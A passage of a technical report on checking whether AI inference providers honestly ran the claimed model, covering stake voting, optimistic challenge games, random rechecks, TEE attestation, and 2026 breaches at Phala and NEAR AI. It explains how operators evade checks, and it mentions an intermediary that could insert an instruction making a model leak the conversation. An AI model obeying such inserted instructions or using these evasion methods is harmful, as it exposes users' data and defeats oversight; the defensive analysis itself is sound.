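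The paper's own figures don't support its best-known claim, that a check takes about 1% as much compute as the original inference. The paper equates this ratio with the prompt's share of all tokens, but that share is 80% in its timing test, which had a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The measured times are more useful. Generating the answer took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33, which is 2.6% as long. Since several verifiers work at once, three of them would use nearly 8% as much GPU time as the original job, which is still a small fraction.

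Unlike *TOPLOC*, this system also checks the generated text. The verifier of the last segment recomputes the next token and compares it with the one the node reported, which catches text that a smaller model wrote. This works when the model always picks the most likely token. For random sampling, the verifier would have to repeat the sampling with the same seed, as in *DiFR*.

### Proof of Logits

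Ambient calls its method Proof of Logits. According to the company, the logits act as a fingerprint of the computation, and validators check hashes of them. Ambient's description includes no detection rates, false-alarm rates or resource requirements. Wang and colleagues mention an overhead below 0.1%, but their source is Ambient's website, so the figure is the company's own claim.

Ambient's description doesn't cover a problem with hashing logits. If the logits from two honest machines differ by a single bit, their hashes will be completely different. Rounding the logits first helps only partly, since 2.449 and 2.451 are almost equal but round to 2.4 and 2.5. The method is reliable only if every machine calculates identically or if there is a further comparison when hashes differ. Anyone considering the method should ask Ambient which of these it uses and how often honest nodes fail on mixed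 hardware.

### What the verifier needs

All these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights and a machine that can run them, or at least the relevant segment. This generally rules out closed models, whose outputs only their developers can recompute. A developer could use the same methods to check a company that hosts its model, but the customer would have to trust the developer's report. Some cryptographic proofs can be checked without the weights.

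The verifier also needs the answer and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. To replay tokens, it needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure as well. If the node uses a small model to draft tokens, it may also have to record how it accepted or rejected each draft. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check for this but haven't tested it. They recommend that hosts adopt a common sampling procedure so that verifiers don't need separate code for different procedures.

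Sending the prompt to a verifier reveals the agent's position to another party. Somebody also has to keep the prompt until the check is over, which conflicts with a promise to delete it immediately. Checking 5% of requests limits the exposure to those prompts, but a policy of checking every large decision reveals the ones outsiders would most like to see.

The agent's owner can avoid this by running the checks on a trusted machine. For an agent that runs hourly and writes one word each time, a rented GPU could recheck every important decision within seconds, but the owner may then find it simpler to just run the model there. An independent verifier makes more sense when many customers share the cost, or when a smart contract needs a verdict from somebody other than the two parties. Using one raises the questions of who picks the verifier and what penalty the node faces for a failed check.

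## Deposits, challenges and penalties

A failed check costs a dishonest node money only if the network has a deposit it can confiscate, a rule for deciding which node is wrong, and someone willing to do the checking. The network can have several nodes answer the same request and vote, accept one node's answer unless another node challenges it, or have other nodes repeat randomly chosen jobs.

### Voting by stake

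In a vote, the answer with the most money behind it wins:

1. Every node locks up a deposit, called its stake, in a smart contract.
2. The agent sends the same prompt and seed to several nodes.
3. Each node publishes a hash of its answer and a random string. Once all the hashes are in, the nodes reveal their answers.
4. The contract adds up the stake behind each answer and accepts the one with more than half.
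5. Nodes that gave a different answer lose their fee or part of their stake.

Suppose five nodes have staked $100,000 between them, and their votes are weighted by stake. Two nodes with $70,000 report HOLD, and three with $30,000 report SELL. HOLD wins even if SELL is correct, in which case the honest nodes pay the penalty. An attacker with slightly more than $50,000 of the stake could control a $200,000 decision and keep its deposit. Giving each node an equal vote would be worse, because an attacker could register a thousand nodes for very little money.

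Bittensor, the network that hosts Chutes, applies the same principle to scores. Validators rate the nodes, and a rule called Yuma consensus caps each rating at the highest level backed by validators who hold at least half the stake. Low-rated nodes earn less and can lose their place in the network.

Voting is also expensive, since five nodes turn a 2-cent answer into a 10-cent one.

### Letting an answer stand unless someone objects

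Optimistic verification avoids most of this cost by having one node do the work and settling disagreements only when they arise. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe a version for AI models:

1. A user or smart contract requests an answer.
2. An operator with a stake runs the model and posts the result on the blockchain.
3. During a fixed challenge period, anyone else with a stake can rerun the job.
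4. A checker who gets a different result opens a dispute. The two sides narrow it down to one small step, which a smart contract recomputes.
5. The loser forfeits its stake, and a successful challenger receives a reward. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final.

In Yao and colleagues' prototype, posting a result took about 226,000 gas, roughly eleven times as much as a simple transfer. A full dispute took about 2 million gas, or a thirtieth of an Ethereum block's gas limit.

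One honest checker is enough to defeat a false result, even if all the others stay silent. Conway and colleagues consider ten checkers who each have a 50% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%, while the chance of an honest majority is only 38%. These figures assume that the checkers are independent, and ten nodes belonging to one company are effectively a single checker. The protection also depends on the honest checker actually checking the result.

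The challenger shouldn't receive the operator's whole deposit. Otherwise, an operator who expects to be caught could challenge itself from a second account and get its money back. If the network pays half to the challenger and destroys the rest, the operator could still recover half this way, so a $10,000 deposit may deter cheating no better than a certain loss of $5,000.

### Finding the wrong step in 20 rounds

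A smart contract can't run a language model, but it can perform one addition. To reduce the dispute to a single operation of that size, both sides run the job on a simple simulated computer. The contents of its memory after each step are called a state, and each side can commit to any state with a Merkle root. They agree on the starting state, which contains the model, prompt and seed, but disagree on the final one.

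Suppose the job has 1,048,576 steps and the operator falsified step 700,000. In each round, the challenger posts its root for the state at the midpoint of the disputed steps, and the operator accepts or rejects it.

| Round | Halfway state | Do the roots match? | Steps still in dispute | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,289 to 786,432 | 262,144 |
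| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,361 to 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,361 to 720,896 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 688,128 | Yes | 688,129 to 720,896 | 32,768 |
| ... | | | | |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 700,000 | 1 |

Twenty rounds of halving reduce a job of 1,048,576 (2^20) steps to a single step. A job with n steps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a trillion steps take 40 rounds.

The two sides now agree on state 699,999 and disagree on state 700,000. The contract needs only the next instruction and the few memory values that instruction uses. In *opML*, memory is a Merkle tree with 27 levels, so a proof for one value consists of 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. The contract checks the values against the agreed root, executes the instruction and compares the new root with the two claims.

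An operator that submitted a wrong result can't win the dispute by lying about the intermediate states. If it accepts a correct halfway state, the false step must come later, and if it rejects that state, the false step must come earlier. Either way, it ends up defending a step that leads from a correct state to a wrong one. A side that stops responding loses when its time runs out.

The simulated computer can't use a GPU and has at most 4 GB of memory, while the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model in the paper takes about 26 GB. Conway and colleagues therefore split the game into two phases. In the first phase, a whole operation, such as a matrix multiplication, counts as one step, and both sides can run it on their GPUs. Once they find the disputed operation, the second phase breaks only that operation into machine instructions.

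Each round also requires waiting for blockchain transactions. Posting 15 intermediate states per round instead of one divides the disputed computation into 16 parts rather than two, which cuts 20 rounds to five.

### Verde and reproducible arithmetic

With refereed delegation, the client hires at least two providers from the start and needs a referee only if their answers differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to AI models. The client can be the referee, because the referee never has to run the whole model.

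For each operation, the providers record its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first entry that differs. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee looks up the correct version in the agreed model.
- If an input differs and should be one of the model's weights, the referee asks both providers for a Merkle proof that it belongs to the committed weights. If the input came from an earlier operation, both providers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee checks which hash matches it.
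- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The correct answer wins as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, a wrong answer wins, and there is no dispute if they all give the same one.

The method relies on honest machines producing identical bits. If two honest providers use different GPUs and their first matrix multiplication differs in the last digit, their hashes won't match. The referee then recomputes the operation and rules against whichever provider rounded differently from the referee's machine.

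Arun and colleagues prevent this with RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on every supported GPU. On an A100, RepOps made Llama 3.1 8B take 98% longer to answer and a 1-billion-weight Llama model take 58% longer. The 1-billion-weight model took 218% longer on a T4, a smaller GPU. Hiring two providers that each take twice as long requires about four times the usual computation, so a 2-cent answer would cost about 8 cents. They leave a smart-contract referee to future work because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

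### Disputes that tolerate rounding

Yao and colleagues' system, TAO, lets providers use ordinary GPU software. Before the service opens, the model's owner runs the model on several kinds of GPU, measures how much the results of each operation vary, and sets the allowed limits at three times the largest differences. A challenger objects only if the provider's result falls outside these limits.

The dispute then proceeds much as before, except that the challenger looks for the first part of the model whose output exceeds its limits. Disputes over the four models tested took 11 to 13 rounds. Finding the disputed operation required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one normal run.

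Two tests can check the last operation. The first uses a mathematical bound on the worst possible rounding error, which is safe for honest operators but loose. If the result falls within that bound, a committee can rerun the operation and vote using the tighter measured limits. This second test has the same weakness as other voting methods, because it needs an honest majority, but the committee members have very little to compute.

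None of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Hidden changes never flipped the model's choice under these limits, but that is less reassuring because the attackers had a large gap to close. For the language model, Qwen3-8B, they were trying to promote randomly chosen tokens that typically started roughly 18 to 26 logits behind the favourite. On average, they narrowed that gap by 0.8 to 2.3 logits, depending on the token and on how loose the limits were. In the trading example, SELL leads HOLD by only 1.0, so a hidden change of that size could flip the decision.

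### Rechecking a random share of jobs

A network can also assign checks itself instead of waiting for volunteers. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose this procedure for Hyperbolic, a company that runs a marketplace for AI computing:

1. The client sends its prompt to a randomly chosen node, which returns a signed answer.
2. With probability p, the network then picks another node, and the client sends it the same prompt.
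3. The client compares hashes of the two answers. If they match, both nodes receive their reward and the client gets a discount.
4. If they differ, the client publishes the hashes and the other nodes vote on who cheated. A verdict needs two-thirds of the votes. The dishonest node loses its penalty, a third of which goes to the client.

Honesty pays if

```
p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))
```

where C is the cost of running the job, R the reward, S the penalty and r the share of nodes the cheat controls. If R is 1.2 times C, S is 150 times C and r is 10%, then p must exceed 0.735%. Checking fewer than one job in a hundred would be enough.

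This formula assumes that a cheat gains only the reward. The paper's general theorem allows a larger gain G, and when G is far larger than the fee, the condition becomes roughly p > G / ((1 − r)(G + S)). At the same checking rate, a $200,000 manipulation requires a penalty of about $30 million. If the network is certain to check that job, the penalty falls to about $22,000, or to about $200 with three random checkers, because the cheat then escapes only if it controls all three. Extra checks on large decisions are therefore much cheaper than very large deposits, provided the attacker can't bribe the checkers after they are selected.

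### Giving checkers a reason to check

If nobody cheats, checking earns nothing, so checkers stop. Cheating then becomes safe again. This is the verifier's dilemma. In Conway and colleagues' model, checking is worthwhile only if the share of dishonest jobs exceeds

```
C / (R + L)
```

where C is the cost of a check, R is the reward for catching a cheat and L is what the checker loses if a false result stands. For an outsider with nothing to lose, a 2-cent check and a $10,000 reward put the threshold at one job in 500,000. An hourly trading agent would take 57 years to make that many requests. An operator could falsify a single answer in that time without giving outsiders a financial reason to check.

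Conway and colleagues propose an attention challenge to deter checkers from skipping the work. The operator first publishes a hash of its address and the answer, which keeps the answer hidden. Each checker then hashes its own address together with the answer it computed. If the resulting number falls below a set limit, the checker must respond or pay a fine. A checker that skipped the work doesn't know whether it has to respond. Checking pays if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the cost of the check. In their example, a check costs $0.001, the chance is 0.1% and the fine is $1, so the expected fine just equals the cost of the check. The scheme adds about $0.002 to the cost of each request.

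This wouldn't work as it stands for the trading agent. A lazy checker could hash the operator's address with each of SELL, HOLD and BUY, see which result matches the published hash, and learn the answer without running the model. The hashes would have to cover something harder to guess, such as the model's internal values, and every machine would have to reproduce those values exactly.

Another solution is to plant errors. Truebit, an early system for checking blockchain computations, requires some operators to submit wrong answers on purpose and rewards whoever finds them. If one job in 1,000 contains a planted error and a check costs 2 cents, the reward must exceed $20 to make checking profitable. That averages 2 cents per job, so the network spends about as much as it would by paying someone to check every job. It must also prevent planted answers from triggering real trades.

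Even paid checkers may copy one another. If they publish hashes of their answers before the answers themselves, as in the stake vote, they can't copy each other from the blockchain, but they can still share results privately. Bittensor introduced a similar delay after validators copied each other's scores.

Wang and colleagues also require checkers to submit randomly selected internal values from their own run, so replying "valid" isn't enough. Their network assigns both answering and checking to the same machines and tries to make the two kinds of request indistinguishable, so that a node can't be careful only when answering.

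### Random selection nobody can steer

All these checks fail if the operator can choose its checker. A verifiable random function (VRF) helps prevent this. The owner of a secret key feeds in some data and gets an unpredictable number and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The same key and data always give the same number, so the owner can't rerun the function to get a different one.

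Each node could check whether it has been selected as a checker by running its verifiable random function (VRF) on the job's identifier and a recent random value from the blockchain. The node is selected if the output falls below a limit that rises with its stake. Nobody else knows it was selected until it shows its proof, which makes bribery harder.

The operator must not control the input either. An operator with 10% of the stake that can keep resubmitting a job under new identifiers will get an ally as its checker after ten attempts on average. The agent's nonce should therefore determine the identifier, and nodes should register their keys before the job exists. Selected nodes that stay silent should also pay a penalty, because otherwise a dishonest node could ignore unfavorable selections.

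Even a fair draw can produce a committee with a dishonest majority. If a fifth of a network's nodes are dishonest, this happens in 10.4% of three-member committees and 1.2% of eleven-member ones. Wang and colleagues allow one appeal to a newly drawn committee. They argue that one appeal is enough if most verifiers in the network are honest, because colluders can expect to lose the appeal and their deposits.

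### Challenge periods and irreversible payments

*Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a competing system, gives seven days as the typical challenge period for optimistic AI checks and calls this too long for most applications. The trading agent makes 168 decisions in that time. If it waits a week before acting on SELL, the price will have moved, but if it acts immediately, any successful challenge will come after the trade.

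Virani identifies the challenge period as a weakness when an answer triggers a payment before the period ends. Confiscating the operator's stake doesn't reverse the payment, and the victim may receive little of the stake. In Zhang and Wang's example, the node's reward is 2 cents and the penalty is $2.50, of which the client receives 83 cents.

Shortening the challenge period means an attacker has to keep honest challengers quiet for less time. Virani warns that an attacker could make it financially unattractive for them to take part. Attackers can also delay a correct answer by challenging it one after another. If each dispute takes an hour, nine dishonest checkers can delay the answer for nine hours, although each loses its stake. Long challenge periods are better suited to payments that can wait, such as the operator's own earnings.

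### What networks were running in 2026

Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*, launched its main network on 22 April 2026, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists *Verde* as running there, but the developer tools Gensyn documents support a more limited conclusion. They are a reproducible runtime called REE, a messaging system for agents, and software for Delphi, its market platform. Gensyn has archived its test-network products and reports that it has no official swarms (groups of machines that train models together) running.

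REE puts *Verde*'s reproducible arithmetic to practical use. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* explains that each run produces a receipt linking the model, prompt and settings to the output. Anyone can rerun the job with the `verify` command and compare the results. REE now handles models with up to 72 billion weights and can split them across several GPUs. The original RepOps experiments covered neither capability. A failed comparison doesn't by itself cost anyone a deposit. Some older receipts fail under the current version, so a network that penalises mismatches has to specify which version to use.

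EigenCloud launched EigenAI on its main network in September 2025 as an early (alpha) release. Operators publish encrypted results, which stand unless someone challenges them. According to EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, a committee then reruns a challenged job inside trusted hardware and compares the bytes. If they don't match, the operator loses part of its stake, and the challenger and committee are paid. The company reports 1.8% extra latency, far less than RepOps adds, but according to *EigenAI*, the system guarantees identical results only on a fixed type of GPU. Encryption also limits who can notice a problem, because outsiders who can't read the prompt can't rerun the job.

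ORA, the company that developed *opML*, offers its checks to smart contracts. A contract submits a request and later receives the answer through a callback, according to dcolley. *Fortytwo* reports that ORA's service had processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a service that nobody checked would have the same record. Prime Intellect used penalties in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2 with untrusted machines, but training a model is a different task from answering a trading agent's requests.

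It is unclear whether any of these networks has ever confiscated a deposit over a wrong model answer. If a network claims it has, a customer should ask to see the transaction, and otherwise ask whether the penalty is enabled. The clearest evidence of model substitution still comes from commercial resellers. They had no deposit to lose, so this evidence doesn't show how well deposits deter cheating.

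## Certificates from trusted hardware

Deposits and challenges work only if somebody reruns the job. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to make the rerun unnecessary by preventing the operator from interfering with the computation. It is a hardware-protected area of a machine that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code loaded there.

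### Protected memory on the processor and the GPU

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The node's ordinary operating system can start, pause and stop the virtual machine. But the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an operator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data.

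A large language model also needs a GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 onwards, have a confidential mode that blocks the rest of the machine from reading the GPU's memory. The GPU and the protected virtual machine agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. Each GPU has its own certificate, which the virtual machine should check before sending that GPU any weights or prompts. A model spread over four GPUs needs four valid certificates, because one unprotected GPU could expose the prompt.

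Inside the virtual machine, a proxy program decrypts each prompt, passes it to a model server such as SGLang, and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

### Checking the certificate before sending the prompt

The certificate is built around a measurement, a hash that depends on everything loaded into the protected area. In simplified form, with H again standing for the hash function, the machine calculates it like this:

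```
m1 = H(0,  firmware)
m2 = H(m1, operating system)
m3 = H(m2, launch settings)
m4 = H(m3, serving software)
m5 = H(m4, hash of the weights)
```

Software can add an item to the chain but can't set the result to an arbitrary value. If the operator modifies the operating system, m2 and every later value change.

For the trading agent, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer publishes the source code and the measurement that an unmodified copy should produce. Anyone can compile the code to confirm the value.
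2. The node starts the virtual machine, and the machine measures each component as it loads.
3. The software inside creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
4. The agent sends a nonce. The software hashes the nonce together with its public key and gives the result to the chip.
5. The chip signs a certificate containing that hash, the measurement, the firmware version and whether debug mode is on. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key, so the agent can trace the signature back to Intel or AMD.
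6. The agent checks the signatures, recomputes the hash of the nonce and public key, and compares the measurement with the published one.
7. If everything matches, the agent encrypts its prompt with the public key and sends it.

The private key can also sign receipts. These are stronger evidence than receipts the operator signs with its own key, because only the measured software can use this one.

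Often someone other than the user checks the certificate. The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI, a company that sells inference inside TEEs, for its assistant Leo. According to Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*, in the first stage of this arrangement Brave checks the certificate and Leo's users see a label, so they must trust Brave. An agent has less reason to delegate the check, since a program can repeat it before every request.

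### What the measurement has to include

A valid certificate identifies the model only if the measurement covers the weights. Many systems measure the software when it starts and load the weights from a disk afterwards. If nothing checks the weights, an operator can run the approved software with an 8-billion-parameter model in place of the 70-billion-parameter one, and the certificate will look the same. The simplest remedy is to put the expected hash of the weights in the measured software and have it refuse to load weights that don't match. CyberInsider reports that the evidence Brave checks includes hashes of both the model and the code.

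Launch settings matter just as much, since they often include the name of the model to load. NEAR AI publishes its settings files. Miller links to one for the model GLM 5.3 Flash, and its file name appears to specify 4-bit weights and four GPUs. From this, a client can tell which compressed copy of the model it is paying for.

Unmeasured settings can also let in malicious code. The security company Trail of Bits found such a gap when it audited the system WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have added a setting that loaded extra code at startup, for example to copy every message to a secret server, and the certificate would still have passed. Meta now restricts what such settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones.

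The certificate must also cover the machine's public encryption key. Otherwise an operator could keep one trusted machine idle, forward its genuine certificate to the agent, and supply the key of an ordinary machine, so that the agent encrypts its prompt for the wrong computer. If the signed hash includes the public key, the agent would notice that the key it received doesn't match the certified one.

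If the measured software also contains the sampling rule and derives the seed from the agent's nonce, the operator can't keep resampling to get the answer it wants, such as HOLD. It can still switch the machine off or delay an answer. Encryption should stop it from choosing which answers to delay, but ordinary encryption doesn't hide length. BUY is one byte shorter than SELL or HOLD, so an operator who wants to block purchases could drop every shorter reply. The software should pad all answers to the same length.

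### Small slowdowns and immediate answers

In confidential mode, the GPU computes at nearly its normal speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the CPU and the GPU. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in 2025 that this mode cut the throughput of language models on an H100 by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. An earlier H100 benchmark by Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues found a loss of just under 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and almost none for the 70B version. The larger model loses less because it does more calculation for each byte that crosses the encrypted link.

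Yin works for Phala, which sells TEE-based inference, but the ETH Zurich result is similar. NEAR AI's own estimate is 5% to 10%, according to BetaNews' *Near AI's confidential computing platform lets companies run AI models securely*. NVIDIA advertises nearly identical speeds with and without protection on its newer Blackwell GPUs. An 8% overhead would add about 0.16 cents to the price of a 2-cent answer, compared with 0.7 cents for deterministic kernels and 6 cents for two providers using *Verde*'s reproducible arithmetic.

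The low overhead is one reason TEEs are probably the most widely used of the stricter checks for agents. They also avoid several problems with rerunning jobs. The agent can act on an answer immediately, rounding differences don't matter, and neither the operator nor a second machine's owner sees the prompt. TEEs also work for closed models if the client has a trustworthy hash of the weights.

Oasis calls TEEs practical because of their relatively low cost, but acknowledges that they depend on particular hardware and are hard to set up from scratch. Its ROFL framework connects off-chain programs to smart contracts on Oasis's Sapphire blockchain and relies on validators as well as hardware certificates. Phala and NEAR AI rent out protected machines on which customers can run models or whole agents.

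These services are still a small part of the AI market. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5%, or about 125 billion, of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published designs for it.

### Operators who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could undermine both the secrecy of protected memory and the certificates on hardware from Intel, AMD and, indirectly, NVIDIA. AMD replied that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope and advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. NVIDIA said physical controls could reduce the risk.

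In September 2026, researchers also made an attacker-controlled virtual machine pass as a trusted one on an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring on a decentralised network, where the operator may keep the server at home, because the manufacturers exclude the attacker that the trading agent needs protection from. A home operator is unlikely to go to such trouble to save 2 cents of computation, but might when a $200,000 decision is at stake.

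In response to one of the 2025 attacks, Phala told its operators to shut down their SGX machines and announced a move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. It said the attack had not affected its own service. Physical attacks have since undermined TDX as well.

Another approach is to check where the machine is. Phala acknowledges that an ordinary certificate doesn't show this or who has access to the machine. Its Proof-of-Cloud system ties each server to a hardware identifier and lists the servers that are in verified data centres. The system relies on witnesses, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, so the client has to trust whoever inspected the data centre. The same article reports that Google Cloud's certificates for TDX and SEV-SNP contain no real endorsement from Google, so even a client of a large cloud company may be unable to confirm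 the location from the certificate.

For large decisions, the agent's owner should find out who has physical access to the machine before looking at any certificate. If only the node operator does, the owner could send the same request and seed to a second TEE, run by a different company in another building. An attacker would then need access to both machines. If the machines are of different types, the owner must also allow for outputs that differ because of rounding rather than tampering.

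### Phala's server in bypass mode

Neither of the two incidents in November 2026 required anyone to open a server. The canary-token study that exposed leaking inference providers drew attention to Phala. OpenRouter dropped three providers afterwards. It has not named them, but it lists an incident report from Phala among the providers' security notices. Miller says the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

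Miller says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes to test software without full protections, but this server was handling customers' requests. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard that the TEE didn't protect. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

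The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether the hardware works, but it shows that a provider can own suitable hardware, advertise it, and still process prompts without its protection. A certificate from one of Phala's correctly configured servers would have been genuine but would have revealed nothing about the server in bypass mode. To rule that server out, a client would have had to demand a certificate from the machine that received its prompt, with the bypass setting included in the measurement. Customers who came through OpenRouter would have struggled to do this because they had no direct connection to the server.

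Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had warned Phala about this kind of mistake. He had reported similar problems in which production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

### The flaw inside NEAR AI's protected area

At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker used two flaws together to run malicious code on the server, inside the protection. SGLang has an administrative route for replacing a model's weights while the server is running. Miller explains that this route could turn incoming data into running code, so it is meant to require a password. NEAR AI had not set one. The company's proxy was supposed to block outside requests to the route, but a second flaw let one through.

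NEAR AI (2026) acknowledges in its incident report that the attacker could have observed requests being processed on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker moved from that server to other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment that didn't use a TEE. Two customers' access keys appeared in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations or uploaded files in its Private Chat product.

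The 18 agents are a warning to agent owners. A provider's label may apply to its model servers but not to the machines that run the agents, and someone can learn as much about an agent's trading position from its logs as from its prompts.

The certificates seem to have worked as intended. They identified the software on the server, and anyone could look up its code and settings, which showed that no password was set. But a certificate doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. It usually describes what the machine loaded at startup, so code that an attacker injects later doesn't change the measurement. An agent that demanded a fresh certificate during the attack would probably have received a valid one and sent its prompt.

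An attacker who can run code in the model server might change answers as well as read them. The proxy would encrypt and sign a false HOLD like any other output. NEAR AI's report covers stolen and exposed data but not altered answers, so it gives no evidence that this happened.

NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company has not said which versions of SGLang are affected or whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. It also has not said whether that server handled any of Brave's chats. Brave had reported in October that Leo runs GLM 5.3 Flash in NEAR AI's TEE, and the settings file Miller cites as evidence of the missing password belongs to that model. This doesn't establish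 that the attacker reached a server Brave was using.

Orca Security had already found three similar flaws in SGLang, two of which let outsiders run code without a password if the operator exposed certain features to the network. Serving software is large and changes quickly, and an attacker who breaks into it can see the prompts it processes, even when it runs inside a TEE.

### How close the volunteers came

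Public code and certificates allow outsiders to look for such flaws. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all. In August, it reported that SGLang's control routes needed no password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. By teemoon's own account, quoted by Miller, its reviews missed both steps of the attack, which were the route's ability to run code and the flaw in the proxy.

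This is fairly good evidence that attestation helps auditors, since teemoon could examine the software NEAR AI was actually using and found half of the problem months in advance. But nobody had to act on the warning. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which underlies both Phala's and NEAR AI's systems. No provider Miller knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in its private inference service.

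### Judging an attested node

An agent's owner, or an auditor acting for the owner, can run the following checks in order. The node shouldn't receive a valuable prompt until it passes all of them.

1. Get a fresh certificate. The agent sends a new nonce and rejects any certificate that doesn't include it, since a node could otherwise replay one from before it changed its software. The agent should also reject outdated firmware. In Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), for instance, a developer of Ethereum infrastructure lists the versions of Intel's TDX module and processor code that fix two flaws announced that day. The checking program itself needs updates too. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22696*, an open-source checker from Phala failed to verify a signature on the data that identifies Intel's certificate-signing component. Users had no remedy except to install the corrected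 version.

2. Reproduce the build. Somebody independent of the operator compiles the published code and confirms that it gives the measurement in the certificate. The auditor then checks that the measurement also covers the weights and launch settings. If a component can't be rebuilt, the owner has to trust the company that made it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google Cloud's firmware, which Google builds with its own private tools.

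3. Confirm that debug mode is off. The certificate shows the hardware's debug setting, which can give the host access to protected memory. A bypass in the provider's own software, like the one at Phala, won't appear in that field. The auditor has to find the relevant option in the code and check its value in the measured settings.

4. Look for open administrative routes. The auditor lists every way to change the weights, software or settings while the node is in service, then checks that each one requires a password and is unreachable from outside. NEAR AI would have failed this check. Routes outside the TEE count as well. Phala (2026) describes an attack on 31 May and 1 June in which somebody edited other customers' virtual machines because the company's control service didn't check who owned them. The attacker replaced a script that runs before launch. Saving the change restarted the machine,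 and the new script sent its secrets to the attacker. An agent that keeps its signing key in such a machine could lose its wallet this way.

5. Match the keys to the certificate. The agent recomputes the signed hash from its nonce and the public key it is about to use. It does the same for the key that signs receipts. A provider may have many servers behind one address, so the agent should stop if a later reply comes from a server with a different key, and ask that server for its own certificate.

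6. Make sure intermediaries can't swap keys or add text. Venice, which resells private inference, encrypted prompts but sent the key for encrypting the reply outside the encrypted part. Its server rewrote that field on every request. KTibow, a security researcher, showed that an insider or intruder at Venice could therefore insert their own key and read the answers. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat the whole conversation. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the key problem. The agent should put its reply key inside the encrypted request and sign the request as a whole, and the software in the TEE should reject any request whose signature doesn't match.

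7. Check for a public log of past versions. The log should keep every certificate and software change, and nobody should be able to delete an entry. If researchers discover a flaw in November, the agent's owner can then find out which earlier decisions ran on the affected version. The agent should refuse any version that isn't in the log, or an operator could run altered software for the one hour when the $200,000 decision is due and restore the approved version afterwards.

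## Cryptographic proofs that the committed model produced the answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the security of the machine, unlike a hardware certificate, which is weak evidence if the operator can tamper with the chip. Even an operator who opened the server and rewrote its software would need extraordinary luck or a broken hash function to produce a valid proof of a false statement. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights or a GPU. The drawbacks are that proofs take a lot of computation to make and that some systems prove only part of what a trading agent needs to know.

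### Turning a layer into equations

A proof system rewrites a model's whole run as claims about polynomials, then tests the claims at random points. For example, two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two values of X. If an operator claims that two such polynomials are the same, the verifier can compare them at one X picked at random from billions of possibilities. If the values match, the polynomials are almost certainly identical.

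This requires exact equations, so the model has to calculate in whole numbers. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying activations by weights and adding up the products. The layer then scales each total down and rounds it. Suppose a total is 29 and the layer divides it by 8, which gives 4 after rounding. The proof system writes this as

```
29 + 4 = 8 × 4 + 1,   with a remainder from 0 to 7
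```

Adding 4, half of 8, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. To report 3, an operator would need a remainder of 9, and to report 5, a remainder of −7. Neither remainder is allowed, so 4 is the only valid answer.

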